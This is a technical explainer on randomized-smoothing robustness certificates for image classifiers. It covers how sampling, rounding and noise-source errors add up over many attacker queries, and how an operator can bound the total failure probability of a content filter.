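# Repeated attempts and query budgets in security claims based on robustness certificates

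## Robustness certificates and the security claims built on them

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning classifier's answer for a particular input stays the same for every input within a stated distance of it. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The certificates that scale most easily to large models come from random sampling, and a sampled certificate has a small probability of being false, by convention at most one in a thousand. That risk is modest for one image, but an attacker can send a deployed system thousands of images, or the same image thousands of times, and an operator who claims the system is secure has to account for all of those attempts together.

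### Adversarial inputs

Many trained networks change their predicted label when an image is altered too faintly for a person to see. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), traces the systematic study of such alterations to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) by treating the search for the alteration as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". These alterations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so a classifier can do well on everyday photographs, including grainy ones, and still fail against anyone who deliberately searches for them.

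The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for adversarial examples during training and add them to the training set. This often helps, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that people usually can't tell whether a given prediction is robust, only that a specific attack failed to change it. Stronger attacks later broke many defences of this kind, and researchers developed certificates to escape the cycle of new defences and stronger attacks.

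The running example is a photo-sharing site with a filter that labels every uploaded picture "allowed" or "prohibited". The site publishes only the allowed ones. An attacker has a prohibited picture that the filter blocks, and wants to alter it so slightly that viewers see the same picture but the filter labels it "allowed".

### What a certificate covers

A certificate of radius R at an input x is the statement that the classifier gives the same label to every input whose distance from x is less than R. Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, or 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes the pixel values far more than that, so a certificate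 of this size does not cover such a rotation, even though a viewer would hardly notice it.

The guarantee covers the stability of a label, not its correctness. If the filter has wrongly labelled a prohibited picture "allowed", a certificate at that picture means only that the filter keeps giving that wrong label throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an input an attacker has already altered can have a certificate just as a clean one can. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and produces the same label with probability 0.75 everywhere, so that every picture would get a certificate.

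The useful certificates for the filter are those for prohibited pictures that it labels correctly. Each one guarantees that no small alteration of the picture will change the label, even if the alteration is made by a method not yet invented.

### Deterministic and sampled certificates

Some certificates are calculated without randomness. Brau and colleagues describe the kind that takes the least computation. It uses an upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant, which means the network's scores change by at most L times the distance the input moves. A label that leads the runner-up by a margin M therefore keeps its lead within a distance of M/(L√2), the certified radius. With L = 1 and a margin of 1.0, the radius is 0.71. One pass through the network yields both the label and the certificate. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same radius, and the certificate is true unless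 the software has errors.

Getting a small L is difficult. The easy way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of an ordinary trained network is to multiply the constants of its layers, but the result is usually so large that the radius is almost zero. Developers therefore have to design the network to keep the bound small, and the attention layers that transformers depend on have no finite constant. Formal verification, another deterministic method, encodes the network as a system of constraints and passes them to a solver. Complete verification is NP-complete for common network types, which rules it out for real-time use on networks of interesting size.

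Sampled certificates avoid these obstacles because they require no knowledge of the network's internals. The method estimates a probability from many random trials and derives a radius from the estimate. The estimate can be wrong by chance, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and raising that probability requires more trials or a smaller radius.

### Randomized smoothing

The standard method of this kind is randomized smoothing. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used it to prove robustness, and Cohen and colleagues then found the exact radius it supports. The method turns any ordinary model, called the base classifier, into a new one, called the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier gives a picture the label that the base classifier would choose most often over all possible draws of random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, added to every pixel value. In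 the filter, σ is 0.5, which is heavy noise that shifts a typical pixel value by about half the range from black to white.

A real system can only estimate the smoothed classifier by sampling, because computing it exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies of the input.

Its robustness comes from the way the noisy copies of two nearby pictures overlap. Suppose the base classifier labels at least a share p of the noisy copies of some picture "prohibited", with p above one half. An attacker now shifts the picture by a distance d. The whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies may land where the base classifier answers "allowed". How many votes can "prohibited" lose? Cohen and colleagues prove that the least favourable base classifier is one that divides the space of pictures by a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the share that remains is

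Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. This share stays above one half, and "prohibited" keeps its majority, as long as d is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

At an input where p = 0.99, the filter's radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A shift of 1.0 would leave "prohibited" with at least 63% of the votes, and a shift of 1.16 could bring it down to an even split. The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more lopsided:

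| Lower bound p on the top label's share | Radius R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The argument requires no assumptions about the base classifier, so the method works for networks of any size or design. (The general theorem uses a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share, which the simpler formula sets at 1 − p.) The formula is also tight, meaning that no larger radius would be valid given only the vote shares, because some base classifier with those same shares fails just beyond R. Real networks are usually more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they found a label-changing alteration within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the pictures they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%.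 An alteration longer than R may well fail to change the label, but the certificate gives no assurance of that.

### Certify and Predict

Everything so far assumes that p is known. In practice it has to be estimated, and Cohen and colleagues supply two procedures: Certify, which produces certificates, and Predict, which produces only labels.

Certify works as follows, with the settings that the 2019 paper used for most of its experiments:

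1. Run 100 noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and take the most frequent label as a guess at the smoothed classifier's answer.
2. Run 100,000 further noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p on the label's true share, using a standard confidence bound for proportions (the Clopper–Pearson bound). With probability at least 1 − α, this bound does not exceed the true share. The usual choice is α = 0.001.
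4. If p is greater than one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain, meaning refuse to answer.

If about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a picture are labelled "prohibited", the lower bound is about 0.99 and the filter's certificate has a radius of 1.16. Certify uses separate copies for the guess and the count so that the copies that suggested the label don't bias the estimate of its support. A wrong guess does little harm, because the wrong label will most likely get less than half of the 100,000 votes, and Certify will then abstain.

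Proposition 2 of the paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the noise Certify draws, if Certify returns a label and a radius R, then the smoothed classifier gives that label everywhere within R of the input.

Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the highest p that the count can support is α^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.91 at σ = 0.5. Certifying a larger radius would require more copies or heavier noise.

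Predict has the simpler task of finding which label the smoothed classifier gives. It runs the base classifier on noisy copies of the input, often just 100, and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. If a lead that large would be unlikely between two equally probable labels, Predict returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies, two labels and an error level of 0.001, it needs a vote of at least 67 to 33. By Proposition 1, the probability that Predict returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's is at most its error level. Cohen and colleagues use α for both this level and the certification procedure's, but an operator can set the two separately, so α′ denotes Predict's level from here on.

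On 2019 hardware, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while Predict with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, so a busy site would want to use Predict to answer uploads. Predict abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. In one ImageNet test at the lighter noise level of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. The filter in the running example does not publish a picture on which it abstains.

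### Results in 2019 and since

The accuracy figures in the 2019 paper are out of date. With σ = 0.5, its smoothed classifier correctly labelled 57% of 500 sampled ImageNet test images. It was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 46% of them, and at a radius of 1.0 for 37%. Later systems use a diffusion model to remove much of the noise from each copy before the base classifier sees it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a system of this type at the same noise level, with 74.4% correct, 64.4% certified at 0.5 and 52.4% certified at 1.0, using 10,000 copies per certificate.

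The procedures are far less dated than the numbers. Sun and colleagues call Predict and Certify directly in their method, which adjusts the noise level to each input, and they keep the overall error level at 0.001. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes α = 0.001 with 100,000 copies as standard practice, though mainly to show how to use fewer. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces part of the sampling with an analytic approximation and cuts certification time by nearly a factor of ten. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing beyond images, to language models that look for attacks in network traffic.

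Deterministic certificates have improved too, but on large problems they still cover less than probabilistic ones. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a Lipschitz-bounded network to two billion parameters. The network labelled 41.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly and certified 22.4% at a radius of 1.0, which is a clear gain on earlier networks of this kind but less than half of the 52.4% above. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in much besides the type of certificate. Still, an operator who insists on certificates with no probability of error would probably have to accept much less coverage at present.

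### From a certificate to a security claim

Suppose the site's operator has run Certify on a prohibited picture and obtained the radius R = 1.16. The operator can then claim that, with probability at least 1 − α (here 99.9%), the smoothed classifier's label is constant within distance R of this picture. The probability is over the noise that Certify draws. Once Certify has finished, the certificate is either true or false, and, as Voráček stresses for confidence intervals in general, the 99.9% does not guarantee any individual result. It means that, on average, at most one in a thousand runs of Certify on this picture would produce a false certificate.

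The site's management, or an auditor, will instead want a claim that *an attacker with at most Q queries succeeds with probability at most τ.* A query is one submission that returns an answer, however many noisy copies the filter evaluates internally. The query budget, Q, is the largest number of queries an attacker can make under the claim. The total failure allowance, τ, is the highest probability the operator will tolerate of at least one success over the whole budget. The attacker succeeds if the filter returns "allowed" for a picture within the certified radius of one that the operator has certified as prohibited.

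Researchers disagree about how much a certificate contributes to a claim like this. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may at present provide "more security theater than actual security", because users hear "guaranteed" and relax their other precautions. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as the way to end the contest between attacks and defences, and treats robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. These positions are closer than they sound, because a true certificate does end the contest inside its radius for the input and classifier it describes, and Cullen and colleagues object mainly to what people infer from it about a whole system.

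The security claim goes beyond the certificate in several ways. The certificate covers one input and one run of Certify, while the security claim covers everything an attacker submits, and small probabilities of error can add up over many inputs. The certificate also describes the smoothed classifier, which no site can run. The attacker instead faces Predict, which votes over 100 noisy copies of the input and can make errors. The 1 − α confidence level holds for an input fixed before the noise is drawn, but an attacker can resubmit the same picture or choose the next one based on the last answer. Neither Certify nor Predict includes Q, so the operator has to set that number and enforce it.

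## What can fail: the certificate and the prediction

Randomized smoothing can err by chance both when Certify computes a certificate and when Predict classifies an upload. An error in Certify produces a false certificate, which stays false for as long as the filter relies on it, whereas an error in Predict produces one wrong answer, and the next query may well get the right one. An operator who adds up the risk over many attempts therefore has to count the two errors differently.

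### Two kinds of error

The smoothed classifier assigns the label g(z) to a picture z. A certificate error occurs when Certify, run on a picture x, returns a label c and a radius R, but g(z) differs from c for at least one picture z at a distance less than R from x. Its probability is at most α over the noise that Certify draws. A prediction error occurs when Predict, run on z, returns a label other than g(z). Its probability is at most α′ over the noise that Predict draws for that query. An abstention counts as neither error.

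The chance that a certificate is false doesn't grow with the number of altered pictures it covers, because chance enters Certify only through the estimate of a single number, the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier labels c. Voráček identifies the failure probability α with the event that the procedure overestimates this share. If the lower bound p is no higher than the true share, the smoothing theorem guarantees the label with certainty throughout the radius. If p is too high, the certificate may be false, but p is fixed before the attacker submits anything, so trying a million alterations of x doesn't make this error more likely.

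Predict draws fresh noise for every query, so every query brings a new chance of error. These errors are mostly a danger near the edge of the radius, where the vote can be close. For the filter's picture with p = 0.99 and R = 1.16, the votes may be almost evenly split at the very edge, and 100 noisy copies then give "allowed" the 67 votes required about four times in 10,000. At a distance of 1.0, "prohibited" keeps at least 63% of the votes, and the chance of error drops below two in a billion.

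Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also choose an alteration inside a true certificate that brings the vote close to even, which makes Predict abstain often. If the vote at distance 1.0 has fallen to 63%, Predict with 100 copies abstains more than three-quarters of the time. The photo site doesn't publish pictures on which the filter abstains, so an abstention is not a breach there, but it would be a failure in a system whose users need an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading label keeps a set margin. For the filter's picture, the formula for the remaining share gives a distance of about 0.74 within which "prohibited" keeps at least 80% of the votes, and at 80% Predict answers more than 99% of the time.

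### Certified in advance

Suppose the operator has a list of m prohibited pictures, runs Certify on each of them before launch, and then answers uploads with Predict. If all m certificates are true and Predict makes no error in Q queries, the filter never returns "allowed" for a picture within the certified radius of a listed one. For the attacker to succeed, at least one of these m + Q possible errors has to occur. By the union bound (the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities), the chance of that is at most

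mα + Qα′.

Only the second term grows as the attacker sends more pictures, because the operator incurs the first term once, before launch.

The sum is valid even if the errors are not independent. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, use this fact to certify every picture in a test set with the same 100,000 noise samples. Each certificate still has an error probability of at most α. Reusing the samples links the failures, so one false certificate may make others more likely, but the chance of at least one is still at most mα. This bound holds for clean pictures that the operator chose before drawing the noise.

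Researchers still state the error level for one input at a time. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), for example, presents a version of smoothing that filters the noisy copies and therefore needs several confidence bounds for each certificate. Its procedure applies the union bound within a single certificate by splitting the permitted error into three equal parts and dividing one of them among the competing labels, so that all the bounds hold jointly "for each input". Whoever deploys the system has to add up the error over the m pictures.

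### Certified on arrival

No list contains every prohibited picture, so the operator can instead run Certify on each upload and publish the upload only if Certify returns "allowed" with a radius of at least some chosen distance r. This protects pictures the operator has never seen.

The argument depends on distance being the same in both directions. Suppose an attacker has altered a prohibited picture x by less than r to produce z, and the filter has published z. Then z has a certificate for "allowed" with a radius of at least r, and x lies inside that radius. If the certificate is true, the smoothed classifier must also label x "allowed". So if it labels x "prohibited", the certificate is false. Certify issues a false certificate with probability at most α, so the probability of at least one in Q queries is at most Qα. This bound doesn't include α′ because Certify supplies the label as well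 as the radius, and a wrong label at z already counts as a false certificate.

All of the risk now grows with the number of queries, and each upload needs about 100,000 noisy copies where Predict might use 100. The filter also rejects harmless pictures whose radius is too small. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses certified robustness to protect privacy, handles such cases the same way in one experiment, counting a query as an abstention if certification fails at the confidence level 1 − α, because "suppressing abstention would overstate the certified guarantee". But in its attack experiments the system always returns a label, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the system abstained. That is a reasonable way to measure attacks, but when the system returns a label no matter how close the vote is, the label no longer has an error level of α or α′.

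The guarantee also requires that the smoothed classifier labels the clean original correctly and that the alteration is smaller than r. A picture altered by more than r can also receive a certificate. *Certified but Fooled Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (2026) studies certificate spoofing, its term for attacks that aim both to mislead the classifier and to obtain a certificate for the misleading input. Lowering α does not prevent this, because such a certificate may be true: it covers the inputs around the altered picture, and the original is not among them.

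### What α measures

The probability that an issued certificate is false can be very different from α, especially for borderline pictures, because α is a rate over all runs of Certify, including those that abstain. Suppose the base classifier labels 49.9% of a picture's noisy copies "prohibited", and Certify's initial guess, based on only 100 copies, is also "prohibited". Certify will then almost always abstain. But in about one run in 10,000, enough of the 100,000 copies it counts will be labelled "prohibited" by chance to produce a certificate for that label. That rate is well within α = 0.001, yet every certificate produced this way is false.

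An operator who screens thousands of borderline pictures and keeps the few that pass may therefore collect a high proportion of false certificates. The bound mα still holds if m includes every picture screened, not just the ones kept, and every repeated run on the same picture. Voráček describes finding that 100,000 copies are too few and wanting to draw more, but having "already spent our failure budget". Running Certify again and keeping the better result adds another α to the bound. Voráček proposes using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every additional copy, so the analyst can look at the count and decide when to stop.

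For many pictures the true error rate is lower than α. Voráček attributes this to the Clopper–Pearson bound that Certify uses. A count of n copies has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the bound can take only n + 1 values. Its error rate can equal α for at most n + 1 values of the true share and is lower for all others. The gap is widest when the base classifier is nearly unanimous. With 100,000 copies, the highest possible bound is 0.99993. If the true share is above that, Certify can't overestimate it, and the probability of a false certificate is exactly zero. With 100 copies, the same is true of every share above about 0.93.

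Just below this threshold the error rate jumps, though not always to α. If the true share is 0.9999, about ten of the 100,000 copies will normally get another label. Certify overestimates the share only if at most one copy gets another label, which happens about once in 2,000 runs, half the rate α allows.

Voráček also offers a randomized version of the bound whose error rate is exactly α for every true share. It gives larger radii, most noticeably for nearly unanimous votes, but removes the standard bound's safety margin. That margin is hard to use in a security claim because its size depends on the true shares, which the operator doesn't know.

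### From a false certificate to a successful attack

A false certificate doesn't by itself let a prohibited picture through. Overestimating the share makes the radius too long to guarantee for the worst possible base classifier, but the attacks by Cohen and colleagues showed that in practice the label often stays the same some way beyond the radius.

Even with the worst possible base classifier, an unlucky sample does little harm when Certify uses 100,000 copies. Suppose the true share is 0.99 and an unlucky run gives a lower bound of 0.9901. The radius is then too long by about 0.002, and only pictures in this thin outer shell can have a different label. The attacker would have to find one of these pictures, and even then the vote would be almost even, so Predict with 100 copies would nearly always abstain. It would return "allowed" only about four times in 10,000, about as often as at the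 edge of a true certificate. A certificate that was wrong by a wide margin would help an attacker far more, but it would require a much larger error in the count, which has a probability far below α.

The term mα is therefore a cautious allowance for sampling error. Certificates that are wrong by a wide margin are more likely to have causes that α doesn't cover.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. This affects deterministic certificates too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) tested linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the nearest input with a different label. Rounding can make the computed distance slightly too long. They found label-changing inputs inside the computed radius for about half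 of their randomly generated classifiers in higher dimensions, and for up to 23% of test pictures with classifiers trained on handwritten digits. These figures fell to about 5% and 0.16% under a stricter test that also allowed for rounding in the measured size of the alteration. When they used a neural network verifier to certify a small, ordinarily trained network, they found label-changing inputs within the certified radius for about 16% of the pictures they tried.

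All of these rates should have been zero. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits at each step of the calculation, and it reduced the success rate to zero on the random linear classifiers. Such small errors do limited practical harm, though. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the radius was wrong in the 13th decimal place, and an attacker gains almost nothing from an alteration just inside the radius when one just outside it would work as well.

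Voráček and Hein found a bigger problem specific to randomized smoothing. The method relies on overlap between the noisy copies of nearby pictures, and rounding can destroy that overlap. With rounded numbers, the exact values that noise can produce from one pixel value differ slightly from those it can produce from another. These differences add up over thousands of pixels. For small pictures with 3,072 values, Voráček and Hein estimate that the probability that a noisy copy of one picture could also have come from a suitably chosen neighbour is at most about two in ten million. A base classifier that responds to these differences can vote one way on the copies of one picture and the other way on the copies of its neighbour.

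They built such a classifier for a single pixel value. With noise level 0.5, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the standard calculation certified a radius of 1.26, but the label changed at a distance of 0.82. They then extended the idea to 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Every picture received a certified radius of 3, but each had an alteration within a distance of 1 that changed its label.

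These classifiers were built to fail, but Voráček and Hein found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones on ordinary networks. They worry that a dishonest supplier could combine a normal network with a hidden component that produces false certificates on a test set known in advance. An operator who buys the base classifier or accepts a supplier's certificates has more reason to worry than one who trained the network in-house.

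The repair they propose draws each noisy pixel value directly from a fixed grid, using random whole numbers and probabilities worked out in advance to high precision, instead of adding noise to the pixel value and letting the computer round the sum. The chance that all the values in 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet-sized picture are correct draws is more than 0.999996. In the single-pixel example, the repaired procedure correctly certified a radius of only 0.6. On 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at noise level 0.5, the standard and repaired procedures both certified 50.2% at radius 0.5 and 33.8% at radius 1.0. The repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per picture when it reused its noise across pictures, against 9.82 for the standard one, and 31.70 seconds when it drew fresh noise for each picture. The repair therefore adds almost no time for certificates computed in advance, but it adds more if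 every upload is certified on arrival with fresh noise.

### Weak or manipulated noise

Certify also relies on its noise being Gaussian. In practice the noise comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output only looks random, and which is often supplied by a software library or cloud service. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined what happens if an attacker controls that generator. They modified a widely used one so that the distribution of its noise had a slightly different shape, then ran Certify on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with 10,000 noisy copies of each and α = 0.001.

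The strongest version of the attack increased one picture's certified radius by a factor of 81. It increased the radius by more than half for 28% of the pictures that kept their label. An attacker could also shrink the radii, which would make the operator waste computation on more copies or refuse good pictures.

Detection depended on how much output the defender examined. Dahiya and colleagues used the test suite that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for random number generators. Three of its tests detected every manipulated version on streams of a million bits. But the minimum recommended length for those tests is only 100 bits, and the two versions that were hardest to detect showed up only above about 100,000 bits. Those two still increased the radius by more than half for 9% and 7% of pictures. A separate test of whether 5,000 noise values followed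 a Gaussian distribution missed one of those two versions. The full NIST suite takes hours to run, which rules out continuous checking. Dahiya and colleagues call for standards that test the noise distributions used in machine learning.

The attack requires a high level of access, but it has a precedent. Dahiya and colleagues cite a generator with a backdoor from the US National Security Agency that a commercial cryptography library used as its default. For the photo site, a bad noise source can invalidate all m certificates at once. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million would not help, because α only accounts for bad luck when the noise is correct. Lowering α′ would not help either, since Predict also relies on noise.

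### One wrong answer among a thousand

Suppose an evaluator checks the certificate with p = 0.99 and R = 1.16 by trying 1,000 altered pictures at a distance of 1.0. The evaluator labels each picture by a simple majority of 100 noisy copies and gets "allowed" once. This result looks like a counterexample, since the certificate rules out any change of label at that distance.

But this result can easily occur when the certificate is true. The certificate guarantees that at distance 1.0, at least 63% of all possible noisy copies are still classified as "prohibited". If the share is 63%, "allowed" still wins a majority of 100 randomly drawn copies about 0.3% of the time. With fresh noise for each of 1,000 candidates, the evaluator should expect about three wrong answers, and the probability of at least one is about 97%. Predict abstains on close votes, so using it would make a wrong answer at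 this distance extremely unlikely. At the edge of the radius, though, even Predict could have about a 35% chance of returning at least one wrong answer in 1,000 tries.

Researchers have disagreed over just such a case. Jin and colleagues also tried their rounding attack on randomized smoothing, using a small network that told handwritten zeros from ones. For each picture they generated 1,000 candidates inside the computed radius, labelled each by the most frequent answer among the noisy copies, and counted the attack as successful if any candidate changed the label. The certificates had α = 0.001. The share of certified pictures on which the attack succeeded was as follows:

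| Noise level | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the attack and gave two possible reasons. First, a bare majority of samples can favor the wrong label by chance, so showing that the smoothed classifier's label has changed requires a clear gap between the two labels' counts. Second, someone who evaluates many candidates will eventually get a lucky result on one of them, and the method didn't seem to account for this.

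The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Success rates fell sharply when the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000, as they would if many of the changed labels were sampling accidents. Success rates also rose with the noise level, and heavier noise tends to make votes closer. But with 10,000 copies, a 63% majority would practically never lose, so the remaining successes must come from candidates where the vote was nearly even or from certificates that were false, and the figures don't show how many came from each. Jin and colleagues say they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's own failure probability.

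An evaluator can settle a case like this by testing the suspicious candidate again with fresh noise and many more copies. The new test excludes the original votes, because the evaluator picked the candidate based on them. With 100,000 new copies, a count of about 37,000 for "allowed" would mean the first result was luck. A count above roughly 50,500 would put the lower bound for "allowed" over one half at an error level of 0.001, and the evaluator could then call the certificate false. A count near 50,000 but below that threshold leaves the question open. If several candidates look suspicious, the evaluator should divide the error level among them.

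For the photo site, a lucky answer is still a breach, because the altered picture is now public. The operator's response depends on which kind of failure occurred. After a prediction error, the operator can keep the certificate and use more noisy copies or a stricter α′. But the operator has to withdraw a false certificate and check the arithmetic and the noise source, since the same fault may affect every other certificate the software produced.

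## How failure probabilities add up over many inputs

A filter that relies on m certificates computed in advance and answers Q queries with Predict has m + Q chances to err, and the probability of at least one error is at most mα + Qα′. At the usual level of 0.001, this bound reaches 100% after a thousand chances and no longer guarantees anything. The operator can restore the claim by lowering α and α′. Lowering α requires little extra computation, because the computation per certificate grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Lowering α′ makes Predict abstain much more often unless the operator also uses more noisy copies.

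### The union bound and the formula for independent errors

Take Q attempts, each with an error probability of at most α, and let V be the number of errors among them. The expected value of V is the sum of the individual probabilities, so it is at most Qα. This is true however the errors are related, because expectations always add. Since V is at least 1 whenever any error occurs, the probability of an error can't exceed the expected number of errors:

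P(at least one error) ≤ Qα.

This argument is the union bound. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, use it for long series of statistical tests. They point out that it limits both the expected number of errors and the chance of making any error, although only the second is needed.

If the errors are independent, the probability that all Q attempts go right is at least (1 − α)^Q, and so

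P(at least one error) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^Q.

With α = 0.001, the two formulas give:

| Attempts Q | Union bound Qα | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | no limit | 99.995% |

These figures are upper bounds. The real error rate of a certificate is zero when the base classifier is almost unanimous, and Predict hardly ever errs unless the vote is close. The chance of at least one error in a thousand ordinary uploads is therefore far below 63%. But an attacker chooses which pictures to submit and will prefer those with close votes, so the operator has to plan for the upper bound.

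When the operator wants a small total error probability, assuming independent errors barely increases the error probability allowed per attempt. To keep the total at τ over Q attempts, the union bound allows each attempt an error probability of τ/Q. The formula for independent errors allows 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/Q), which statisticians call the Šidák correction. For τ = 0.001 and a large Q, this is about 0.05% larger than τ/Q. Tian and Ramdas also found that their version of the Šidák correction gained almost nothing in simulations. The operator may as well use τ/Q, which doesn't require defending an assumption of independence.

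### Errors with a shared cause

Errors often have a common cause, for instance when the operator uses the same noise samples to certify every picture. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) provides another example, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. The method trains N classifiers (1,000 in one experiment), each on a random sample of the training set, and uses the votes of these same classifiers to certify many test pictures. One unlucky set of random samples can therefore distort many certificates together.

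Suppose an operator holds 1,000 certificates, each false with probability exactly 0.001. On average one of them is false, regardless of how the errors are related. If the errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that every certificate is true, and when any are false, it is usually only one or two. If the certificates are always either all true or all false, there is a 99.9% chance that all are true and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are false. If no two can be false at once, exactly one is false every time, and the union bound is exact.

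So a shared cause can make a failure less likely but much more damaging. The operator can't claim the lower probability without knowing how strongly the errors are linked, so Qα remains the safe figure. An operator who also worries about the damage may prefer to draw separate noise for each picture, even though the union bound doesn't require it.

### A claim about the average and a claim of no exceptions

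Published results in this field are mostly averages, such as "46% of test pictures are correct and certified at radius 0.5". Sampling error hardly affects a claim like that. Cohen and colleagues show this in Theorem 6 of their 2019 paper. Suppose Certify runs on m test pictures and, for Y of them, returns the correct label with a radius greater than r. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the true share of pictures at which the smoothed classifier is correct and robust to distance r is at least

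(1/(1 − α)) × [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)].

The first deduction, α, allows for the average number of false certificates. The other two allow for the chance that the number exceeds this average, and they shrink as the test set grows.

For 10,000 test pictures, an observed certified accuracy of 60%, α = 0.001 and 99.9% confidence (ρ = 0.001), the three deductions are 0.0010, 0.0012 and 0.0002, and the bound is 59.8%. With only 500 pictures, the number Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet, the deductions total about one percentage point. They plotted the corrected and uncorrected figures for one of their classifiers, found that the curves almost overlapped, and reported the uncorrected figures.

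The same 6,000 certificates give almost no support to the claim that all of them are true. Certify can issue a false certificate only for a picture where the smoothed classifier is not both correct and robust to distance r. There are about 4,000 such pictures, and each is falsely certified with probability up to 0.001, so the 6,000 certificates could include about four false ones on average. If the errors are independent and each has probability 0.001, the chance that no certificate is false is about 2%.

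Theorem 6 also assumes that the runs of Certify are independent, which the union bound does not require. Independence makes random variation largely average out over the test set. If the operator reuses one set of noise samples for all the pictures, the errors may occur together and the theorem no longer applies.

Statisticians make a similar distinction between the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those announced, and the familywise error rate, which is the probability of even one false result. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) describes the familywise error rate as more stringent. An average is the right measure for comparing two training methods, but the photo site needs the stricter measure because an attacker needs only one failure and is looking for it.

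### What a smaller α costs a certificate

To keep the total at τ = 0.001 over a billion certificates, each one needs α = 10⁻¹². If all n noisy copies agree, the certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000, the largest certifiable radius falls from 3.81σ at α = 10⁻³ to 3.45σ at α = 10⁻¹². At the filter's noise level of 0.5, it falls from 1.91 to 1.73. Covering a billion inputs instead of one therefore reduces the radius by less than a tenth.

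The operator can also keep the radius by using more computation. The formula depends on α and n only through ln(1/α)/n, and ln(1/α) is four times as large at 10⁻¹² as at 10⁻³, so 400,000 copies restore the full 3.81σ. Each thousandfold increase in the number of certificates adds 100,000 copies to each certificate. On the 2019 hardware, 400,000 copies would take more than seven minutes per ImageNet picture. That is tolerable for a list certified before launch, but too slow for uploads that someone is waiting for. *RRISE* (2026) still identifies the computation needed to sample for each input as the obstacle to using smoothing where answers have to be quick.

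Most pictures don't get a unanimous vote. For those, the loss in radius is smaller:

| Copies that agree, of 100,000 | Radius at α = 10⁻³ | Radius at α = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.45σ |
| 99,100 | 2.33σ | 2.28σ |
| 80,000 | 0.83σ | 0.81σ |
| 60,000 | 0.24σ | 0.23σ |

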